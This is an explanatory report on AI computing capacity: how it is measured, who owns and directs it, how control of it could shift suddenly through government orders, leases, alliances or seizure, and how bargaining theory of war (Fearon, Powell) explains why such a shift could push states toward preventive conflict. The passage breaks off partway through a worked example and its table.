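# Rapid mergers of computing capacity and strategic stability between powerful actors

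## What computing capacity is and what counts as a rapid merger

Computing capacity, or "compute", is the stock of specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the data centres that house the chips and the electricity that powers them. New capacity takes months or years to build, but control over existing capacity can pass from one company or government to another much faster. A rapid merger of compute is a large transfer of this kind that brings capacity controlled by separate actors under the direction of one, whether by law, contract, takeover, alliance or force.

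Whether such a merger would make conflict more likely is a question about strategic stability, which exists when no side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to engage in an arms race in peacetime. The strategic balance is the distribution of power that shapes what rival actors believe they could gain or lose by fighting. A state makes a preventive attack to avoid facing a stronger rival later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

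### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and the other large designers are Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. A data centre holds thousands or hundreds of thousands of these chips, with the cooling, power supply and cabling that let them work together on one task.

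Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model to answer questions or carry out work for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Much of the hardware can do either job, so an actor that gains control of a data centre can switch it from serving customers to research, and a rival would have to take that into account.

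States care about compute because models have so far improved as compute has increased. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, likens compute to oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated in few hands, and possible to control. Better algorithms could make compute less important by letting developers do more with fewer chips. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS answers that developers also use such savings to train larger models, so efficiency and spending on chips have risen together. This is a good answer on the demand for chips, but it leaves open how much a given increase in compute improves a system, and IAPS concedes that nobody knows whether the past relationship between the two will continue.

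Production is also hard to speed up. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes an estimated 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Because demand is well above supply, an actor that wants much more compute within weeks has to get it from someone who already has it.

### Why analysts count both chips and watts

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a bare count of them says little. Analysts commonly convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses this definition:

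H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

The H100e unit is based on chips' specifications on paper and is misleading for some work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by peak 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold by an index of capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through long tasks by itself. That index depends heavily on memory and the speed of communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, adds that one Nvidia GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the older H200 by Epoch AI's estimate, a far larger gap than the one between their peak speeds.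 However, when Epoch AI checked the index against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput. Two stocks that are equal in H100e may therefore differ considerably in value to whoever acquires them, depending on the age of the chips and the intended use.

Electricity limits how many chips an actor can run, and companies that keep their chip counts secret sometimes publish their power capacity. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100e, assuming OpenAI meant the power drawn by its computing equipment. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, the result would be up to 30% smaller. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a figure in gigawatts is of little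 use unless we know what it includes.

Gigawatts and H100e can also give different pictures of who is ahead. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. China's share of world AI compute is larger when measured in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11% in gigawatts, using Epoch AI's ownership data. New York Times reporting relayed in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts Chinese companies' total at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is just under 6% of all the chips sold by then.

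### Owning, hosting, renting and directing

Statements that a country or company "has" a certain amount of compute run together four relations that often belong to four different parties.

Owning compute means holding legal title to the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

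A state hosts compute when the data centres are on its territory. It can inspect them, tax them, cut their power or send in the police, whoever owns them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that host countries will shape who controls AI and how people use it. That probably overstates the power that comes with location alone, since a host that overrode a foreign owner would lose investment and perhaps face retaliation.

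Renting compute means paying its owner to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rent virtually all the capacity they use from their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Directing compute means deciding which tasks the chips perform. The tenant usually does this, and the company whose models are running may not. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own chips, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control. Epoch AI roughly estimates that counting those chips as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter. At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is the owner, the United States is the host, and Anthropic is the tenant that directs the work.

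A compute merger is a change in the last of these relations, direction. A laboratory that takes over a competitor's entire site on a lease has carried out a merger, even though no chip has changed owner. It is not a merger if an investor buys a data centre and leaves the existing tenant in place, because only ownership has moved. Direction comes in degrees. A tenant's control lasts only as long as the owner honours the contract and the host state permits the work, so an actor has less secure control over compute it rents abroad than over compute it owns at home.

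### Who has the compute

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e. Not all of this capacity was running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Its later estimates for the five best-supplied developers in December 2025 are as follows.

| Developer | Compute in use, median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
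|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operating stock if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI's summary that the five probably had less than half is fair, but it depends on the installation delay. Either way, a great deal of compute lies outside the leading laboratories, where it is used to rank advertisements and videos, serve cloud customers, and run smaller developers' models. Google owned around five million H100e, about a quarter of the world total, and DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's share.

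The newest estimates by country come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data. China's share by number of chips is higher, at about 18%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) attributes the gap between China's chip count and its computing power to a reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

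These shares refer to where the chips went, while the figure of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies refers to ownership. That figure appears to leave out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings China to about 1.8 million, or 9% of chips sold worldwide, which is close to the customs-based share. The range is so wide that outsiders do not know China's total to within several hundred thousand H100e.

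Nearly all public figures on computing capacity trace back to Epoch AI, so outlets that repeat its numbers do not independently confirm them. A country's share is also different from the capacity its government directs. Epoch AI's "China" category covers companies based in the People's Republic, whether or not the state owns them, and the largest American holdings belong to private firms whose chips mostly serve commercial customers.

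### How fast is rapid

The world's AI computing capacity is growing so quickly that a large increase is not in itself remarkable. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found average growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The latest figure, for the year to mid-2026, is 2.6-fold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the capacity added through chip sales each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth of the total stock will settle towards the same rate. There is some sign of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI considers it statistically insignificant and possibly only a lull between chip generations.

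A gain counts as sudden only if it outruns this ordinary growth. If the stock multiplies by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years an actor that merely keeps pace will have *g*^*t* times what it started with. A merger that multiplies its capacity by *m* at a stroke brings it to the point it would otherwise have reached when *g*^*t* = *m*. Solving for *t* gives the conversion:

years gained = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

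If the world stock of compute triples each year, doubling one's own compute thus equals ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years of growth at that rate, or between seven and eight months. The table shows other cases, in months.

| Capacity multiplied by | At 2.6-fold annual growth | At 3-fold | At 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 25.2 | 23.1 |

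When an actor adds capacity gradually, its gain on the field is the time the field would need to grow by the same proportion, minus the time the actor took. If the field triples its capacity every year, an actor that adds 32% in a quarter has only kept up. An actor that doubles its capacity in a quarter has gained about 4.6 months, because the field would take about 7.6 months to double.

A merger of a given size is equivalent to more months of growth when computing capacity is growing slowly, so a slowdown in chip production would make mergers more consequential. The advantage also lasts if both sides then grow at the same rate, because the ratio between them stays the same. The value of *g* needs to be chosen carefully, because particular actors do not grow at the world's average rate. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a doubling is equivalent to only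 six months of growth. The formula also measures only hardware, so an eight-month gain in chips may not produce an eight-month gain in what the resulting systems can do.

### Three test cases

Suppose first that a firm doubles its capacity by building. The world total rises and no one else loses the power to direct any capacity, so this is build-out and not a merger, however large it is. The firm may even lose ground. If it takes twelve months to double while the world stock triples, it ends the year more than four months behind the pace of world growth. Firms that build faster than average, as OpenAI has done, can alarm their competitors, but those competitors have some time to respond while the sites are being built. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy find in their financial model that the time needed to bring a data centre into operation affects its returns more than electricity prices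 or taxes do, which suggests that construction is a significant constraint.

If a state takes over foreign-owned data centres on its soil, the chips stay where they are and statistics by location do not change. But direction of the chips has passed from one country to another, so this is a merger in the full sense, provided that the state can operate what it has seized. The seizure also reduces the other state's capacity by the amount the first state gains. Suppose that each of two states has companies directing a total of 10 million H100e, and that 5 million of the second state's total is located in the first. After a seizure, the first state directs 15 million and the second 5 million. If capacity triples each year, the first state's gain is equivalent to 4.4 months of growth and the second's loss to 7.6 months, so transferring a quarter of their combined stock opens a gap of one year.

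In the remaining case, two laboratories of equal size in one country pool their chips under a single management. This is a merger by the definition, and the managers now jointly direct twice the capacity that each laboratory's managers directed before. The national total is unchanged, so a rival state that judged its position by national totals would have no new reason to fear or attack.

Such pooling can therefore alter the balance between states only if concentrated compute is worth more than the same compute dispersed. If *V*(*c*) is what a laboratory can achieve with an amount *c*, the country gains when *V*(2*c*) is greater than 2*V*(*c*). If only the best single system counts, as it might in a contest for some decisive capability, *V*(2*c*) need only be greater than *V*(*c*). A joint laboratory can attempt a larger training run and avoid duplicating experiments, and Epoch AI notes that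 greater capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. But the pooled chips may be in distant data centres and come from different designers, which makes it hard to use them for one run, and two independent teams may find ideas that a single team would miss. The merger affects the balance among companies either way, because the remaining laboratories face a competitor with twice the chips as soon as the agreement takes effect.

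## Ways one actor's computing capacity could jump

One actor could gain control of a large stock of chips through a government order, a private contract, an agreement among allies, or force. So far, only private contracts have clearly moved a large amount of AI compute between rivals, and the best-documented case took about a month. The other routes could move more, but each has obstacles that would slow the transfer or reduce how much compute the new controller could use.

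### Consolidation by a government

The most detailed account of a state-run compute merger is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. By August 2027 in the story, the leading American laboratory, OpenBrain, directs 20% of the world's AI compute, American companies together hold 70%, and China holds 10%. The White House plans to take the trailing American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead comes under threat. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50% and leave the American total at 70%. OpenBrain's compute would grow 2.5-fold, equal to 11.5 months of growth at the latest world rate of 2.6-fold a year.

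The plan in the story relies on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is weaker than the plan requires. The Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. A separate power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A president could therefore make a cloud company sell its capacity to OpenBrain more easily than hand OpenBrain the company's buildings, though either step would count as a merger.

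Such orders could take effect quickly. Federal rules give a supplier two to three weeks to accept or reject a priority order, and the Act protects suppliers from damages for breaking other contracts to comply. However, it is doubtful whether the power to allocate "facilities" extends to most of a company's data centres, and the companies would have good reason to sue. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Its main use in AI has been much milder. In 2023 the Biden administration invoked it to make developers report large training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

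A president who seized data centres without clear authority might soon lose them. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than eight weeks later that he had no such power. Eight weeks of control would matter little in ordinary AI development but a great deal in the autumn of AI 2027, when OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

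Official support for an American programme predates the scenario. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for their suppliers. These measures would mostly have funded new capacity and given the programme priority for chips, so they are closer to building capacity than to merging what already exists.

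Actual programmes pool less computing capacity than the commission or the scenario described. President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to join its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for scientific research, but those machines already belonged to the department. Since 2022 China has been building a national computing network that sends work from the crowded east to data centres in the west. The network could make a later consolidation easier, but it does not put the country's chips under one laboratory's control.

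China consolidates much further in AI 2027. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent and share their data and compute. The collective starts with almost half of the country's compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 the collective has nearly everything except chips at sites too exposed to American cyberattack.

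Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario he co-wrote, projects that China's share of world compute will stay at around 13%, while the part that goes to AGI development rises from 2–3% of the world total to 12% by the end of 2027. China would achieve this fourfold relative increase by redirecting chips it would have anyway. The increase is larger than OpenBrain's 2.5-fold gain because Chinese compute starts out more scattered and less of it goes to advanced AI.

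Beijing would also face fewer legal obstacles than Washington. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered mobilisation, and the Communist Party can pressure companies without invoking any law. Moving researchers and building secure sites with enough power would be the slow steps. The scenario's start date for nationalisation has passed, and there is no clear public sign that China has begun it.

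### Leases and company mergers

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic as expecting more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. xAI had taken 15 months, from April 2024 to July 2025, to build the site to that size.

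The lease enlarged Anthropic's capacity only modestly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100e in December 2025. Colossus 1 equals 23% of that, or 2.6 months of growth at the 2.6-fold rate. Anthropic had presumably grown by May. If its compute was quadrupling every year, it would already have had about 2.1 million H100e, and Colossus 1 would have added 13%, or a month and a half of growth at the 2.6-fold rate.

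SpaceXAI gave up a much larger share, about 45% of its December total. Epoch AI reports that the company was planning to expand a newer site, Colossus 2, to around 1.4 million H100e. The Miami Herald cites an internal memo that put the utilisation of xAI's chips at 11%, and infers that the company had more compute than it needed for its own AI. This is plausible, but the figure may overstate how much compute was idle, because engineers often measure utilisation as a share of a chip's theoretical peak, and Epoch AI assumes only 30% for a large training run. Leasing out chips that really are idle adds more to the tenant's work than it takes from the owner's.

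Anthropic appears to have paid heavily for speed when it rented computing capacity from SpaceX. The companies did not disclose terms at signing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Epoch AI later gave the price as up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Basenor's *Anthropic Will Pay SpaceX $1.25B/Month for AI Compute* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, gives a matching monthly price and says that the contract runs to May 2029, though the end date is less certain than the price. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build and equip, so a year's rent may be comparable to the cost of the whole site. A tenant might accept this because delay is also expensive. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than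 $500 million over its lifetime.

On the day of the agreement, Elon Musk also announced that xAI, already part of SpaceX, would cease to exist as a separate company. This large reorganisation was hardly a compute merger, because Musk already ran both companies and had the final say over the same chips before and after.

A merger between laboratories under different management would take longer. Their boards would have to agree, and in the United States companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and wait at least 30 days. An investigation can add many months. An ordinary lease of computing capacity usually does not require this procedure, so leasing is the fastest lawful way to move a large amount of compute.

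Many leases could also add up to a large shift, even if no single deal is large. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. The price of renting chips has risen by around 30% in 2026, so further growth of this kind will become more expensive. Rivals would also have years to watch the shift happen, whereas they had less than a month's notice of the Colossus 1 transfer.

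### Pooling between allies

Governments could combine compute through a treaty or a looser agreement in which each member contributes money or machines. In one of the two most developed recent proposals, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call for a coalition of democracies to pool sites, electricity generation, capital and supply chains. This would help members build new data centres faster, so it counts as build-out.

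The other proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), includes a merger in the strict sense. It argues that mid-sized powers should coordinate their existing and planned capacity to train models nearly as good as the best American ones. The members would share a few core facilities and distribute some work among national sites. The economic argument is that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not, so several countries can split a training bill that none could afford alone.

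These countries have little computing capacity to combine now. Abecassis and colleagues count 79,000 H100e in the G7 countries other than the United States, against 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. Their list of known clusters covers only about a tenth of the world's operating chips, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but these would be newly built and depend on American chip suppliers.

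An alliance that included the United States would be far larger, but most of its compute would already be American. By the customs-based estimates, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. If every country except China put its chips under American direction, America's capacity would rise by a quarter, equal to 2.8 months of growth. The real gain would be smaller, since American companies already own some of those chips.

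Pooling compute among allies would also be slow. Abecassis and colleagues cite as a precedent CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose founding states signed its convention in 1953 and ran its first accelerator in 1957. They propose giving appointed managers more freedom because lengthy consensus procedures have held back earlier multinational projects. Even so, each government would have to justify committing scarce compute to a project it did not control, and in a serious dispute it could take back the machines on its own soil.

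### Seizure abroad and the loss of chip supply

A state can take physical control of a foreign-owned data centre within a day by sending in the police, but operating it is harder. The state would need passwords, management software, spare parts and staff who know the site, and the owner might lock it out remotely or erase the models stored there. The hardware would still be valuable, but getting it running might take weeks.

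There is no well-known case of a state seizing a large AI data centre, but a recent dispute over ordinary chips suggests what might follow. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's factories in China. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Seizing compute from a state that controls the supply of replacement chips would be even riskier.

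A host can also deprive a foreign tenant of compute by evicting it, without keeping the compute for itself. Dean estimates that China uses about half of the AI compute outside the United States and outside the largest Chinese companies, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. If those two countries ended Chinese tenancies under American pressure, China would quickly lose capacity, and the hosts could rent the same chips to someone else.

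A crisis over Taiwan would change shares more slowly. In AI 2027, Taiwan's TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, which leads Chinese hawks to urge action against the island. A blockade would leave existing chips running and give China no new capacity. But if it stopped all chip deliveries to the United States, American compute after one year would be only 38% of what it would have been with 2.6-fold annual growth.

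China would still need time to draw level. Suppose that the American stock stands still at 72 units while China's grows from 10 by a factor *g* each year:

years to parity = ln(72 / 10) / ln(*g*)

This gives 2.8 years if China's stock doubles each year and 1.8 years if it triples. Both growth rates are probably too high, because many of China's best chips also come from Taiwan and a blockade would interrupt that supply. TSMC's factories in the United States would also reduce America's loss.

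China could also slow American construction by withholding key data-centre components. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation into what a national AI programme would need, reports that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for these parts. An embargo would delay new sites but leave existing ones largely unaffected, at least until parts wore out. Attacks on data centres would change each country's share of computing capacity faster than any embargo.

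### Whether scattered sites can work as one

An actor that acquires chips by any of these routes will usually have them in several places. This matters less for work that needs little communication between sites, such as serving customers, generating training data and running small experiments. Anthropic, for example, said that Colossus 1 would improve capacity for its subscribers, and the site can serve them without a fast link to Anthropic's other data centres.

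Training one large model is a demanding use of combined computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a hypothetical run that uses 10 GW across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. In this method, called data parallelism, each site holds a copy of the model, processes part of every batch of data, and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine their results before starting the next batch.

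The model in Epoch AI's example has 72 trillion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the run takes about 100 days. It needs around 1.8 million updates, so each may take no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants communication to add at most 5%, or about a quarter of a second per update. The time depends on how far the signal travels and how much data it carries:

communication time = (length of fibre × delay per km) + (size of update ÷ bandwidth)

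Light in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so distance adds only 0.024 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the update takes another 0.19 seconds on a link of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second. The total of about 0.22 seconds is within the limit, and the run would take at most five extra days.

The bandwidth is 30 times that of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, yet Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A sudden merger would leave little time to lay this fibre, which Epoch AI assumes the owner installs along with the new sites. With a MAREA-sized link, each exchange would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the computation itself, and the run could take more than twice as long. Dean thinks it unlikely that OpenAI's chips in 2024, rented from at least three providers, were connected well enough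 for a run larger than its biggest single cluster allowed.

Training a model across separate sites already works on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. But Epoch AI's calculation also assumes identical Nvidia equipment, which a merged fleet would rarely have. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon need different software, so engineers would have to adapt the training program and check that the results agreed. A laboratory such as Anthropic, which already uses all three, could do this sooner than one that has only used Nvidia's.

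Differences in speed are easier to handle, as long as engineers divide the work to match. Suppose one site can process 300 units per second and another 100. If each takes a share in proportion to its speed, together they process 400 per second. If they split the batch equally, the faster site has to wait for the slower one and the pair processes only 200 per second, less than the faster site could alone. Old chips with too little memory for the task might have to be used for other work.

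Displacing existing customers could cost more than overcoming either distance or mixed hardware. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and whoever took over that half would have to keep serving its customers or cut them off. The Colossus 1 agreement works out to $50,000 per H100e a year ($15 billion for 300,000 H100e). This is an upper limit on the lost revenue, because part of the payment is for Colossus 2 and the price may include a premium. At that rate, cutting off the customers who use one million H100e would forgo up to $50 billion a year, not counting the harm to businesses that depend on the service.

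Customer contracts can therefore considerably reduce the computing capacity a merger adds. In AI 2027, the American plan would transfer 30% of the world's compute to OpenBrain. If half of the transferred compute were serving customers the government was unwilling to cut off, OpenBrain would have 35% of world compute available for its own work instead of 50%. The gain would fall from the equivalent of 11.5 months of growth to seven.

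### The routes compared

The sizes below refer to control of chips, before any loss from poor connections, mixed hardware or customer contracts.

| Route | Speed | Size | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American priority orders for compute | Weeks, unless courts intervene | 2.5-fold for the leading laboratory in AI 2027 | High, since displaced companies and customers would object | Fairly high: a court or a later president could end the orders |
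| Chinese national consolidation | About a year in AI 2027 | Fourfold or more for AGI development, on Dean's projections | Low for instructions to companies, high for new sites | Low once staff and chips have moved |
| Lease between companies | About a month for Colossus 1 | 13–23% for Anthropic | Low without an announcement: satellite images of Colossus 1 showed no major change | High when the contract ends |
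| Merger of two laboratories | Months, or more than a year if regulators investigate | Twofold if they are equal | High | Low after they combine teams and systems |
| Pooling between allies | Years | At most 25% for the United States | High, because budgets and agreements are largely public | Moderate: members can withdraw their sites |
| Seizure of data centres abroad | A day to occupy, perhaps weeks to operate | Limited to foreign-owned sites on the host's soil | High, at least to the owner | Possible in law, but trust would take longer to restore |
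| Loss of chips from Taiwan | Months to years | No new capacity for China; up to 62% less for America after a year than it would have had | High | Low if the factories suffer damage, higher after a blockade |

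## Why a sudden shift in power can lead to war

Some of these routes could move a large amount of compute from one state to another within weeks. Since the 1990s, political scientists have worked out, mostly without AI in mind, how a fast change in relative power can make war a rational choice. They treat war as a failure of bargaining, in which something stops two sides from reaching an agreement both would prefer to fighting. Lake and Wan (2025) judge in *Paradigm Shift* that the field's widely used textbooks have replaced an older view, in which states simply fight for victory, with this one.

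### Why costly wars are a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the best-known statement of the theory. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree at the outset on the terms the war would eventually produce. A state's expected gain from fighting therefore does not by itself explain why it fought, because it could have gained more from a settlement that shared out what the war would have destroyed.

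Fearon gives the example of two players who bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, and any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better than fighting. In general, if the prize is worth 1, the first side wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *a* and *b*, both prefer peace whenever

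*p* − *a* < first side's share < *p* + *b*

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total loss from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon thinks states can usually settle disputes over them with side payments or by linking the dispute to other issues. Powell (2006) adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two states could even hold a lottery for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

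### Private information and commitment problems

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each state has private information about its own forces and resolve, and an incentive to mislead its rival about them. Suppose each player in the $100 example believes it has a 75% chance of winning. Each now values war at $55, and no division of $100 can give both that much. They could compare their evidence, but a player that looks stronger gets better terms, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

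The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 fits this account. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the quality of its own army. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

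The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. This can happen even if both sides know all the facts and agree on the odds, because no court or police force can enforce agreements between states. Powell argues that commitment problems explain some wars better than private information does. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Many civil wars also last for years after the two sides have learned each other's strength.

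Pre-emptive war is one result of a commitment problem. Suppose that a player in the $100 example wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and only 25% of the time if its opponent does. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to each player, so no division of the $100 can give both of them enough to stop them wanting to attack, even though both would be better off with a peace they could enforce. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. Even in July 1914, European leaders with extreme views about the value of attacking first did not reason that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle.

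Preventive war arises because a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to staying as accommodating as it is now. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack later. Before the First World War, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have offered to show restraint in the Balkans, but even a sincere offer would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pressed harder there and left Austria-Hungary little choice but to give way.

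Powell shows that preventive war, pre-emptive war and conflict over strategic territory have the same underlying cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that holds back from a first strike loses power because its opponent can then strike first. A state that gives up a strategic hill has less power in the next round of bargaining. More generally, suppose that two sides share a stream of benefits, neither can commit to how it will act in the future, and each can secure a share by force at some loss. Bargaining breaks down when the amount that one side could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting.

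### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields one unit of benefit in every period. Both value a benefit in the next period at *d* times the same benefit now, so permanent control of the prize is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10 units if *d* = 0.9. The declining state wins a war with probability *p* if it fights now and *q* if it fights later, and war reduces its benefit by *c* units. The rising state can concede at most all of this period's benefit to keep the peace.

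In the next period, the rising state will offer only enough to make its rival indifferent between peace and war. The declining state can then expect *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*, or zero if that figure is negative, because it could always give up the prize without a fight. It therefore attacks now if

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

The left side is the value of war now, and the right side is the value of the best peace on offer. Fearon derives the same condition without the floor at zero.

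If *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, war now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 units to the declining state. If it waits, its position in the next period will be worth 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 units, or 1.8 in today's terms. The rising state would have to hand over 2.2 units now to make up the difference, but the prize yields only one unit per period. It could promise to hand over the rest later, but by then it would have no reason to keep that promise.

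The table shows how far the declining state's chances must fall before it attacks. The last column assumes that the declining state sets the terms in both periods and that war costs both sides *c*.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of war now | Attacks if *q* is below (rising state sets terms) | Attacks if *q* is below (declining state sets terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
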